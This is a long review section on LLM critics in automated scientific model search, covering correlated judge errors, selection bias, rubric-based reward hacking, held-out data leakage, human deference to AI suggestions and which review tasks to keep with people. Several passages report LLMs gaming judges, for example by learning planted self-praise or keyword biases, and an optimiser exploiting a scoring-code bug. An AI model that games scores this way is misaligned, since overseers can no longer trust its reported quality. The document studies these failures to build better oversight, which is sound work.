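The usual advice is to use a critic from a different company. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps by having 15 open LLMs judge the same true and false claims. They used probes, which are simple classifiers, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe but rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

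The formula shows why the benefit is so small. For two judges who each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint errors from 9.8% to 8.2%. Leaving the correlation at 0.36 but improving one judge so that it accepts only 15% of false claims has the same effect. If a critic from another family is less accurate, the lost accuracy could easily outweigh the lower correlation. Gorbett and colleagues also point out that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's output, as in a model search. An equally accurate critic from another family is still the better choice, because it avoids most self-preference.

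### Panels and stronger critics

Several critics are less independent than their number suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine LLMs from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth is

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

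where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18, and no number of similar judges could raise it above about 2.6. The corresponding figure for human annotators was 5.8. The panel's majority verdict was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items and the best single judge on 71.8%, while independent judges would have reached about 94%. People often disagree about these items, so some of the "errors" are probably defensible readings.

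Larger panels do no better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth about two votes on similar tasks. In smaller panels, they found that replacing one or two of the strongest judges with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. On the Colombian law questions, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

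Majority voting may be the wrong way to use a panel. A model search could instead accept only unanimous verdicts and send every other candidate to a person. In Kohli's data, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on about 29 of those. This rule would have sent the other 681 to people, catching many errors but saving less than a third of the work.

Researchers can detect some shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues put a claim and its opposite to each language model separately. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. For a scientific model, the claims might be that raising a parameter makes old memories fade faster and that it makes them fade more slowly. Applied to the language models' written answers, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It can't detect the error if two critics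 consistently misread the parameter in the same way.

A stronger critic misses fewer flaws, and the formula shows that this matters. But Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also share more of their mistakes. Yang and colleagues tested 20 LLMs and found that the more capable ones often showed as much self-preference as the others, or more. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared LLMs with another kind of judge, called a decision model, and found that errors stayed correlated across the two kinds, even with each vendor's higher-tier models. In practice, a team that can afford the strongest LLM as its critic will usually want it as the generator too, which would leave the model reviewing its own output.

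### Data and tools that the generator lacked

Giving the critic new information is the most promising remedy for shared errors, because it can work even when the critic and the generator have learned the same things. SCALAR supports this indirectly, since a model could usefully criticise its own work once it had the reference solution. Programmatic checks can also provide new information.

The critic still has to interpret that evidence. In the slot-machine example, it could run the code, record a win on one machine, and see that the other machine's estimate moves too. If it thinks the rule works that way, it will take the movement as confirmation. It needs the published equation to notice the bug, though data can help even without the equation, because the buggy model fits no better than chance. That poor fit is a reason to send the model to a person even if every critic has approved the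 code.

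## Gaming the stated criteria

A critic's mistakes do more damage inside a search than outside one, because a search selects for high scores. Criteria gaming means raising a candidate's score on the stated criteria without improving the quality the criteria were meant to measure. It can happen even if the generator isn't trying to cheat, because a search that keeps high-scoring candidates keeps any that the critic overrated along with the good ones.

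A candidate can score higher than it deserves through luck or revision. When a search produces many candidates, the winner is often one that the critic happened to score too high. If the generator revises its candidates in response to the critic's scores or comments, it can drift towards faults that the critic regularly misses.

### The luckiest of a hundred candidates

Suppose a critic's score is a candidate's true quality plus an error:

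score = quality + error

Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2, or a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 values from a normal curve lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, so the winning score is about 3.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much of a score is real. When both means are 0, it is

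expected quality = score × var(quality) / [var(quality) + var(error)]

When quality and error have equal variances, each makes up half of the winner's score. The critic is right on average across the 100 candidates, but it overrates the winner by about 1.8.

| Variance of the error | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality | Winner's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
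| 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.5 |

In the last row, error makes up four fifths of the winning score. The least reliable critic picks the worst winner but gives it the highest score of any winner. Its choice from 100 candidates is about as good as a choice from 10 by a critic with an error variance of 1.

The calculation overstates the problem when candidates share errors. A critic that is equally lenient towards every candidate raises all the scores together and doesn't change the winner. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the selection bias for machine-learning programs on 58 data sets, and it grew from 0.11 percentage points of accuracy with 2 candidates to 0.27 with 80. The paper attributes the small size partly to testing every candidate on the same items, which made errors cancel. Real scores also don't follow a normal curve exactly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward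 optimization* (2026) found departures mainly at the extremes, which is where a large search finds its winner.

Luck can still inflate scores when the test is small. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had LLMs repeatedly rewrite their own instructions for tasks such as classifying questions and solving school mathematics problems. The loop kept a rewrite if it produced more correct answers on a small set of items. With 16 items, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Ordinary code marked the answers, so a biased LLM judge can't explain the gap. GEPA, a program that improves prompts, had the same problem. With 16 items, its measured gain on a set of banking questions was 18.8 points, but the real gain was 1.2.

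### Revising towards a blind spot

Under the calculation's assumptions, a larger search never produces a worse winner. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises both the winner's average quality and its average error from 1.8 to 2.3. The errors grow slowly because the search finds them only by chance.

Revising candidates in response to a critic's feedback can spread the effect of a scoring error. Suppose a critic adds a point for a familiar technical term, whether or not the term fits the model, and 5% of the first candidates contain one. After a few rounds of feedback, every candidate might contain one. Each would get the extra point without being a better model, and scoring them again would not expose the error because the critic would repeat it. Quality can also fall if the rewarded feature displaces something useful.

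Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting known biases in an LLM judge. They used reinforcement learning, which trains an LLM to produce more of whatever scores well, and added a bonus for one irrelevant feature at a time, such as certain words or self-praise. Nobody told the LLM about the bonus, but it learned to exploit it in six of eight settings, generally sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. In one setting, the LLM scored 42.8 on a test of health questions before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus, and 36.1 after training with the self-praise bonus.

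### When a rising score stops meaning progress

Gao and colleagues had already measured a similar decline in 2022. They studied reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for people, and smaller ones learned from its choices and acted as judges. In one test, called best-of-n, an LLM wrote n responses and a judge picked one. The true score, as given by the large model, followed this curve:

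true score = d(α − βd), where d = √[ln n − (n − 1)/n]

The constants α and β depend on the judge. The distance d measures how strongly the search selects, and it grows slowly with n, from 1.9 at n = 100 to 2.4 at n = 1,000 and 3.2 at n = 60,000. The true score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls, even though the judge's own score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

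Best-of-n doesn't revise responses, so picking alone can also make the winner worse. This contradicts the simple calculation, which assumes normally distributed errors. Gao and colleagues think the main reason is that judges fail on responses unlike the ones they were trained on. If the judge badly overrates a few odd responses, a large enough search will find them.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found a similar divergence without any training. GPT-3.5 edited college application essays for five rounds, while a second copy scored each draft against a rubric and suggested changes. The judge's scores rose and then levelled off, while human ratings fell in the last round. Of the four rubric items, only grammar and punctuation kept improving according to both the judge and the human raters. The divergence was weaker with GPT-4, whose later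 drafts people rated more highly. Both LLMs are now very old.

Newer experiments on science and medicine show that better judges help. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained LLMs to answer open-ended questions, with an LLM judge marking each rubric item. At regular intervals, they had three stronger LLMs check the items that the judge had newly marked as satisfied, and measured the share that all three rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 63% to 75% in science and from 39% to 65% in medicine. With GPT-OSS-120B, a much more accurate judge, it stayed between 19% and 28% in science and between 15% and 21% in medicine.

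The rubric was also a problem. In medicine, even when the LLM had been trained with the stronger judge, the panel preferred its answers to the original LLM's on 85.8% of questions when using the rubric. Without the rubric, the panel preferred the original LLM's answers on 78.4%. The trained LLM's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material. A rubric for scientific models could easily have the same imbalance, since it is easier to list what a good model should include than every way it can go wrong.

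These training runs involved far more optimisation than a typical model search. GeCCo, for example, writes thirty candidates and never changes the generator's weights. With lighter optimisation, judges often help. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that using a judge to pick the best of several responses or to guide revisions consistently improved the results. In Hatzel, Steindl and Strich's *Review Arcade* (2026), up to ten rounds of edits guided by an LLM reviewer raised the reviewer's overall score for only 36% of 984 papers. A critic can therefore improve a search even when its final score exaggerates the improvement.

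### How each criterion can fail

A search can get around a penalty on parameter count without anyone planning it. If thirty candidates are identical except for a decay rate fixed at thirty different values, and the search keeps the best, it has fitted the decay rate. BIC adds no penalty for this because it doesn't count constants written into the code as parameters. A test like SciLaws-Bench's anti-hacking check might flag the number, but the winning code would not show how many other values the search had tried.

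An LLM critic can rate an arbitrary mechanism as plausible because it is described in familiar vocabulary. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running automatic prompt improvement for contract review and code assessment. In one case, an LLM judge compared explanations of contract faults with those of human reviewers. The optimiser began adding the judge's preferred terms to every explanation, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at finding faults did not improve. The test sets in this field report were small, but it is easy to believe that adding those terms raised the pass rate. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in 21% of the wrongly credited rubric items, their judge had accepted an answer because it was on the right topic.

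A model might pass a rubric item such as "reflects limited memory" because its comments mention memory, even though its code doesn't limit it. A better criterion would be whether the model's accuracy drops when there is more to remember, which a simulation can test.

Tidy comments can also hide faulty code. Wahi reports that an LLM judge rated a program 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised its conventional style, although the program never released the memory it used and would eventually crash. A human expert gave it 1. Four rewrites of the judge's rubric, including rules aimed at this kind of fault, did not improve its agreement with the reference scores. Making the judge write its reasons before its score raised exact agreement slightly, from 23 to 28 of 54 programs, but another LLM had assigned most of the reference scores.

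Predictive fit can mislead without an LLM judge, as when DisCo's unchecked searches produced invalid models with artificially low BICs. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, give an example with valid code. An LLM agent tried to improve the part of an ecosystem model that predicts how much land burns. Two candidates had nearly the same overall score:

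| Candidate | Overall score | Change in score for boreal forest |
|---|---|---|
| More aggressive | 0.6774 | −0.086 |
| Gentler | 0.6767 | −0.004 |

The aggressive candidate improved the average by predicting less fire in regions that rarely burn, but predicted too little in boreal forest, which does burn. A separate judge that had the regional results rejected it. This is a single case, but any average can hide this kind of failure. The same thing could happen in a psychology experiment if a model fitted most participants slightly better but one age group much worse.

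### Testing the defences

Held-out data can correct an exaggerated measure of fit. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused items removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. This makes the reported fit more accurate but doesn't improve the search's choices. Hu and Tang also tried choosing a winner on half of the items and keeping it only if it also won on the other half. Over whole runs, this did no better than keeping whichever version scored highest.

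Held-out data also lose their value as a test if the search keeps using them. In an experiment reported in *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for ways to predict an AI model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32. Six models were each left out of the fitting in turn, and the agent saw only each method's error in predicting the left-out model's score. Over 34 candidate methods, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, which the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

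The search therefore must not have access to the final test data. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) found that Agent Laboratory, a system that automates research projects, let test results influence which candidate it selected. Measurements made after the choice, like the later pulses that Slautin and colleagues used, can't influence it. Even then, the data test only fit, so they can't show that a mechanism is arbitrary or reveal a bug in the scoring itself.

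Hiding the rubric stops the generator from copying its wording, but scores alone can reveal which features a judge rewards. Wang and colleagues' LLM found the planted biases without reading any description of them. A better test is to keep a separate set of criteria hidden until the end. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that optimising for one set of rubrics lowered an LLM's score on another set from 10.4 to 7.0, a decline that the first set's scores alone would not have shown.

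Hiding criteria also gives the generator less to learn from, which could matter because even GeCCo's very limited feedback had a large effect. A compromise is to vary which criteria count. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignored a random part of the rubric at each training step. On science questions, a stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak when training used the full rubric and 16.4 points when half the criteria were dropped, so dropping criteria reduced the gaming but did not stop it. On medical questions, dropping 60% gave results half a point worse than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained to guide the LLM, but this comparison used only one training run of each kind.

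Fixed scoring code always gives the same result for the same candidate, and persuasive comments can't change it. It can also override a critic. Xie and colleagues instruct their reviewer LLM to score an equation no higher than 0.45 when the equation's predictions are very unreliable, and a line of code could enforce that cap even if the LLM didn't follow the instruction. Wahi's system rejects any change that fails a mechanical check, whatever the LLM judge decides.

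Code measures only what somebody programmed it to measure, and the program may be wrong. In an early version of Wahi's system, the optimiser replaced a judge's scoring rubric with placeholder text. The judge stopped returning ratings in the expected format, so the scoring code silently gave everything a 3 out of 5. These scores happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings, so the broken version won. The optimiser had exploited a bug in the scoring code, much as it might exploit a critic's blind spot. A failed calculation should therefore count as a failure rather than receive a default score.

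**A fresh critic for the final choice** has given the generator no feedback to adapt to. In the example with 100 candidates and an error variance of 1, a new critic with independent errors would give the winner an average score of 1.8, which matches its true quality, instead of the first critic's 3.5. If both critics scored all 100 candidates and the search used the average, the winner's quality would rise from 1.8 to about 2.0.

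That benefit shrinks if the critics share errors. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an LLM revised papers in response to one AI reviewer. A second AI reviewer, whose comments the LLM never received, also scored the revisions higher. *AppliedScientist* treats this as evidence of genuine improvement. The second reviewer's scores do make it less likely that the LLM gamed a single reviewer, but both reviewers might favour the same superficial changes. A new critic using the same rubric would also miss whatever the rubric leaves out, as the panel's verdicts on the medical answers showed.

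A new session with the same LLM can still help. Pan and colleagues found that another copy of GPT-3.5, which had not seen the earlier drafts and comments, gave scores close to the human ratings. In the wildfire example, the judge was the same LLM as the agent, but it worked separately and was given the regional results. Any critic that makes the final choice is no longer independent once its objections go back to the generator.

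**Limiting the number of rounds** can stop a search before further optimization makes the results worse. When Yang and colleagues trained an LLM on medical questions, its score from the stronger judge peaked at around step 240 and had fallen by step 600. The score from the judge used in training kept rising, so it couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Choosing the limit requires an independent measure, such as occasional human ratings or criteria that the generator never sees.

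A limit doesn't reduce the effect of luck, which can affect the first choice among thirty candidates. It can also end a search that is still making progress. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger judge on medical questions, performance on an outside benchmark was still improving at the last checkpoint. With the weaker judge, performance peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. A limit that suits one critic may therefore be wrong for another, so a team that changes its critic would have to set the limit again.

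## Which parts of human review can be handed over

An LLM critic may be ready to do some of the jobs in model review but not others. These jobs are defining the problem and the criteria, screening the candidates, choosing among the finalists, deciding what data to collect next, accepting or rejecting a theory, and taking responsibility if that decision turns out to be wrong.

### Arguments for and against relying on people

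In *Can we automatize scientific discovery in the cognitive sciences?*, Jagadish and colleagues argue that human involvement at every step makes research slow and narrow. Years can pass between a hypothesis and its publication, and researchers tend to stick to the experiments and kinds of model they already know. In *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models from Raw Time-Series*, Shrikant, Andelfinger and Cai (2026) add that experts judging the same simulation may reach different conclusions.

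Human reviewers also miss many critical flaws. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for reviewers of scientific papers, checked reviews against a pooled list of such flaws. Human reviews found 31% of them, and the best LLM system found 64%. At least 3.6% of the flaws the system reported were invented. Most papers get several human reviewers, who together would find more than 31%, but often only one person reviews a cognitive model.

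Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) make the opposing case in *Automating the practice of science*. They point out that a machine needs a well-defined objective, and give the choice between scientific models as an example of a task whose goal is partly subjective. They also think people should stay involved in judging whether research achieves its goals, because those goals depend on changing human needs. In basic science, people want to understand the result, and a more accurate model may be harder to understand.

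They also describe a "paradox of automation". The more efficient an automated system is, the more each remaining human contribution matters, because one uncorrected error can spread through everything the system does next. They note that the paradox would disappear if automation were flawless.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. Human review is slow, which is a good reason to automate the checking of thousands of candidates, but subjectivity is a reason for people to set the goals. The technical limits that Musslick and colleagues describe have also become outdated faster than their argument about goals, which would hold for any LLM.

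### AutoCog, the most automated case

AutoCog runs the whole research cycle on human decision making, including experiments with real people. Researchers supply the task, the participants' instructions, limits on the possible experiments, the format for a theory's code, and two starting theories. In the task, which resembles GeCCo's decision-making task, experts of known accuracy rate two products. In one starting theory, take-the-best, people follow the most accurate expert who rates the products differently. In the other, the weighted-additive rule, they add up all the ratings, weighted by accuracy.

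Each cycle then works like this:

1. For each theory, an LLM proposes an experiment that should favour it, and a metric, which is a function that turns participants' choices into one number. Code simulates both theories and accepts the proposal if the metric would reliably separate them with 25 participants. If every attempt fails this test, the system runs the last one anyway.
2. The system recruits 25 new participants online for each of the two experiments.
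3. Code compares the metrics for the real choices with those for choices simulated from each theory. It draws the theories' parameters from preset ranges and does not fit them to the participants.
4. An LLM arbitrator reads the theories, their code and the results. It decides which theory to revise, and whether to rewrite only the code or replace the whole theory.
5. Another LLM writes up to ten revisions. Code simulates each one on every experiment so far and keeps it only if it matches the human data better than the best earlier revision.

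In the last step, an LLM critic comments on each revision. If it approves a revision that failed the numerical comparison, code overrides the approval. The choice of revision therefore depends on human behaviour, but the arbitrator chooses which theory to drop.

In the first human study, which had ten experiments and 250 participants, the best theory's error fell from 0.093 after the first cycle to 0.0097 after the fifth. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a product, so the predictions went from being off by roughly 30 percentage points to roughly 10. But AutoCog had revised its theories on these same experiments. The improvement was much smaller on an older study that it had not used, where the winning theory's error was 0.038, or about 19 points, compared with 0.054, or about 23 points, for the weighted-additive rule.

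In the second study, ratings could take more than two values, and AutoCog ended with two theories tied at an error of 0.018. One was that ratings have diminishing returns, so a rise from 0 to 1 counts for more than a rise from 4 to 5. The other was that people only register whether a rating is good enough. The good-enough theory correlated slightly better with the data, but when the researchers plotted its predictions, they saw that it predicted a near-even split for 54% of the product pairs, compared with 20% for diminishing returns, so they chose diminishing returns.

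Jagadish and colleagues then preregistered the predictions of the diminishing-returns theory, publishing them and the planned analysis before collecting data, and recruited 150 new participants. When the theory's predictions differed from those of an older rule, participants' choices matched diminishing returns on 63% to 68% of trials. Participants also preferred an advantage at the low end of the scale to an equal one at the high end 58% of the time. A third predicted effect was small, with choice rates of 77.4% and 74.5%, and its two-sided confidence interval included zero. The study confirmed a new prediction about human behaviour, which is an impressive result for a theory that an LLM wrote. But it did not include the good-enough theory among the alternatives, so it did not directly test the researchers' choice.

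The system can also find theories that an LLM would be unlikely to suggest. Jagadish and colleagues simulated participants who followed odd rules, such as alternating between the products or trusting the least accurate expert who distinguished them. AutoCog recovered four of six such rules within five cycles, finding the exact mechanism in at least two of three runs. The other two rules were to rely only on the least accurate expert and to choose against the majority of three standard strategies. Their errors were much larger, at 0.14 and 0.21, and AutoCog took 20 cycles to reach theories that behaved similarly. Data can therefore overcome an LLM's preference for familiar theories, at least when the simulated choices contain no noise.

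### Defining the problem and the criteria

AutoCog leaves people to decide how theories are judged, and their decisions affect the outcome. For example, its score does not reward parsimony, and the arbitrator's prompt includes advice that a new theory is often better than a new version of an old one.

Shrikant and colleagues hand over more of the job. In their system, AutoCred, an LLM reads the description and output of a simulation, writes criteria, weights them, plots the output and scores each criterion. Code then adds up the weighted scores. For a simulated flock of birds, the LLM gave alignment a weight of 0.35, cohesion 0.30, avoiding collisions 0.20 and turning 0.15. The score for one run was

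0.35 × 0.96 + 0.30 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.93 + 0.15 × 0.95 = 0.95

AutoCred easily detected blatant failures. It gave a predator–prey simulation about 94% when both species survived and about 10% when the researchers chose settings that made the wolves die out. Shrikant and colleagues also tested a model of financial returns, requiring it to show larger swings after losses than after gains, which it cannot do. AutoCred still gave the model 84% to 87%, compared with 96% to 98% without the requirement. When they disclosed that the model treats gains and losses alike, the score rose to 91% to 93%.

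They consider this correct because the requirement contradicted the model's description. But a bank that needed the missing behaviour would want the model to fail. The LLM chose between two conflicting instructions, and only someone who knows what the model is for can say which should take precedence.

Shrikant and colleagues claim "reduced reliance on continuous human oversight", but they did not measure human effort. The only time they report is about 15 seconds of computing per simulation run. To support the claim, they would have to compare how long experts take with and without AutoCred, including time spent checking its criteria and weights. They conclude that AutoCred "cannot replace human expertise and oversight".

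LLMs also seem poor at noticing what a list leaves out. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined reviews of instruction files for coding agents. About 25% of human reviewers' comments concerned something missing, compared with 5% of AI reviewers'. In 109 of the 139 cases (78%) where both had reviewed the same AI-written file, people caught a concern that the AI had missed. In a separate test, the best of three AI reviewers reproduced only 3.9% of 1,912 human concerns, although the scoring was strict. Instruction files are not scientific models, but a rubric is also a set of instructions, and a missing criterion is hard to detect later. A critic can usefully suggest criteria as long as people decide which to adopt.

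### Screening candidates

Screening is the easiest job to hand over because many faults are concrete and a person can confirm them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers. The best single LLM, GPT-5.5, found 71, and several LLMs together found 91. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports similar figures of 71.6% for GPT-5.5 and 83.3% for all the models it tested combined.

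Combining critics also adds false alarms. If three critics each wrongly flag 5% of sound models, and their errors are independent, together they flag 14%. Among thirty sound candidates, they would flag about four instead of the one or two a single critic would flag. This matters little if a person or a programmatic check then examines the flagged models, but more if the search discards them automatically.

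*Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* also compared what people and LLMs write about. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty or the paper as a whole. The paper suggests that AI reviewers list the concrete problems while people make the broader judgements. This division is sensible, but comment counts don't show whose judgements were right.

### When people read the critic's comments

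*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to find bugs in code. CriticGPT found more planted bugs than experienced contractors, who typically took about 50 minutes per review. Contractors who started from its comments wrote more complete reviews than those working alone. These assisted contractors found about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself and reported fewer invented ones, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms.

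Later studies found a serious drawback to replacing people with an LLM, which is that people catch some mistakes the LLM misses. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on tasks such as checking facts and spotting unsafe plans. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of items and Claude Sonnet on 65.3%, but their mistakes differed enough that someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have scored 78.0%. People's errors correlated with an LLM's at 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two LLMs, so a person is a more independent second reviewer than another LLM.

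Showing people Sonnet's suggestions reduced that independence considerably. On the items Sonnet had got wrong, people's accuracy was 36.7% without help and 20.6% when they chose from a short list of its answers. Their accuracy rose on the items Sonnet had got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed, which hid the drop. Help from Gemini, which divided the task into parts and filled in most of them, had a similar effect.

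*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found the same pattern with a list of two answers. People gained 17.4 percentage points on items where the AI was right but did not gain significantly where it was wrong. The problem did not appear when the task was divided into parts, possibly because people answered those parts without seeing the AI's answers. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found that raters relied too much on a single complete AI output and that showing them two contrasting outputs seemed to help. Scientists working in their own field may defer less than these raters did, but nobody has tested this with reviews of scientific models.

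One remedy is for reviewers to record their own verdict before they read the critic's. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) describes a randomised trial of a similar approach at the ICLR conference, which offered reviewers LLM feedback on reviews they had already written. About 27% of them made changes, and evaluators found the updated reviews more informative, which doesn't necessarily mean they were more accurate.

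### Choosing finalists

When AutoCog's second study ended in a tie, the researchers broke it by looking at plots, which showed that one theory predicted too many even splits. A check for this is easy to code for future runs, but somebody had to notice the problem first, and neither the error score nor the correlation had revealed it.

Once code has removed the Pareto-dominated candidates, an LLM critic can describe how the remaining candidates' predictions differ. People should make the final choice for now, because LLMs are unreliable at selecting the best of several formulas or proposals.

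### Deciding on new data

The evidence is better for letting an LLM propose experiments. Jagadish and colleagues replaced parts of AutoCog and counted how many of three runs recovered a known strategy. Perseveration means repeating the previous choice, and take-the-worst means following the least accurate expert who distinguishes the products.

| Version | Take-the-best | Perseveration | Take-the-worst |
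|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AutoCog | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| A fixed measure in place of the LLM's metrics | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random experiments | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random experiments and a fixed measure | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The LLM's proposals mattered most for the unusual strategies. However, each cell had only three runs, and the versions with random experiments also lacked the check that an experiment can separate the theories, so the LLM's proposals may not explain the whole difference. In another control, the LLM received neutral instructions instead of being told to favour one theory. The experiments separated the theories about equally well, but none of the three runs recovered perseveration.

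None of these controls removed the arbitrator, so nobody knows whether its choices are better than those of a one-line rule that always replaces the theory with the larger error.

Mistakes in choosing experiments were also fairly cheap for AutoCog. It paid each participant 80 cents, so a useless experiment wasted about $20 in payments. A useless week on a particle accelerator would cost far more, and a medical experiment can hurt someone. Even for AutoCog's short online tasks, people had set up an ethics protocol with consent procedures. An LLM can therefore choose among cheap and harmless experiments within limits that people have approved, but people need to approve each costly or risky experiment individually.

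### Accepting a theory

A simulation by some of AutoCog's developers illustrates the risk of accepting theories automatically. Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026), in *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, had LLM agents argue for three theories of how people sort things into categories:

- **GCM:** people compare a new item with the examples they remember.
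- **SUSTAIN:** people group similar items into clusters.
- **RULEX:** people learn a simple rule and memorise the exceptions.

GeCCo wrote programs for the theories, the agents proposed experiments, and code picked the most informative one and updated the probability of each theory. The researchers generated the data from one theory at a time and replaced up to 40% of the responses with random ones. Without noise, the system always identified the true theory. It identified GCM at every noise level and SUSTAIN at all but the highest. When RULEX was true, the system failed to identify it whenever more than 10% of the responses were random, and tended to give a wrong theory a higher probability.

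Ordinary code did the calculations, so an overly generous critic can't be the whole explanation. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that GeCCo tends to write models in the style of GCM and SUSTAIN. If its RULEX programs were poor versions of the theory, the system would have rejected them and counted their failure as evidence against the theory. An expert on RULEX might have noticed that the programs didn't match it. AutoCog has the same weakness, because it checks that a theory's code runs and predicts behaviour but not that the code matches the theory's written description.

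The case for handing over acceptance is therefore the weakest. None of these systems meets all four premises that replacement requires, and AutoCog's best evidence came from a new experiment that people designed. For an important theory, people should check the code against the description and then ask for a preregistered test like that one, on data the search could not have used.

### Auditing what the critic accepts

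For less important models, people could let a critic accept them and check a random sample. Suppose a share p of the accepted models is faulty. The chance that n randomly chosen ones are all sound is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Reviewers who check 59 accepted models and find no faults can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below 5%. If the rate were 5% or more, the probability of finding no faults in 59 models would be at most 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.0485. At the same confidence level, ruling out a rate of 10% takes 29 models with no faults, and ruling out 1% takes 299. If reviewers find one faulty model among the 59, the upper limit on the fault rate rises from 5% to about 7.8%.

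This assumes that the reviewers would recognise every faulty model. If they recognise only half, 59 clean reviews show that the rate is below 10%, not 5%. If they recognise 31%, the share of critical flaws that human reviews found in *PRISM*, the limit is about 16%.

McAleese and colleagues found direct evidence that a review that finds no faults can be wrong. They took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless". A second person working without help rated about 6% of such answers poorly. When people checked problems that CriticGPT had reported, they agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious. The two figures are not directly comparable because CriticGPT had picked which answers to recheck. Still, auditors would probably find more faults if they read a critic's comments after recording their own verdicts.

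Auditing 59 models at 50 minutes each takes about 49 hours. A GeCCo run selects one model, so a laboratory would need 59 runs to fill the sample and would have to review every model selected. Sampling saves work only when a critic accepts hundreds of models, as it might in a study with a separate model for every participant. The audit's result applies only to the same generator, critic and kind of task, so a team that upgrades its LLM needs a new sample.

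### Sampling the rejected candidates

If human reviewers check only the models that a critic accepts, they can't find the good ones it rejected. A critic that rejected every unfamiliar theory could still pass this check.

Suppose a critic screens 1,000 candidates, accepts 100 and rejects 900. If people check 59 of the rejected candidates and find none that deserved acceptance, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the rejected candidates deserved it. But 5% of 900 is 45 models, nearly half as many as the critic accepted. To lower that limit to 9 models, people would have to check 299 rejected candidates and again find none that deserved acceptance. Because rejected candidates usually outnumber accepted ones, even a low error rate among them can mean that many good models are lost.

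Besides the random sample, reviewers can check rejected candidates that did very well on some other measure. In the microscopy study, these would have included the voltage-only law, which PySR ranked first and Gemini's instructions ruled out. Reviewers can't use these targeted cases to estimate an error rate, but the cases are more likely than random ones to expose a bad rule. Reviewers should also receive accepted and rejected models mixed together, without the critic's verdicts, because the studies of assisted raters suggest that reviewers who see the verdicts tend to agree with them.

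### Answering for errors

Musslick and colleagues point out that nobody has settled who is accountable when an automated discovery does harm. It could be the people who built the system, those who used it, or those who acted on the result. They suggest that journals could require human authors to submit a critical evaluation of any article an automated system produced, so that someone has at least understood it.

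An LLM critic can help with part of human review. AutoCog logs every experiment, verdict and theory, so researchers can trace where a mistake began. LLMs can also keep looking for mistakes after acceptance. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used GPT-5 to search published AI papers for objective errors, with a second pass to remove false alarms. But when a search finds an error, a person still has to correct the paper, warn those who relied on it and decide whether to keep using the system. Someone who approves hundreds of models unread can take the blame for a faulty one but does nothing to prevent it, so the person responsible needs the time and authority to reject what the critic accepts.
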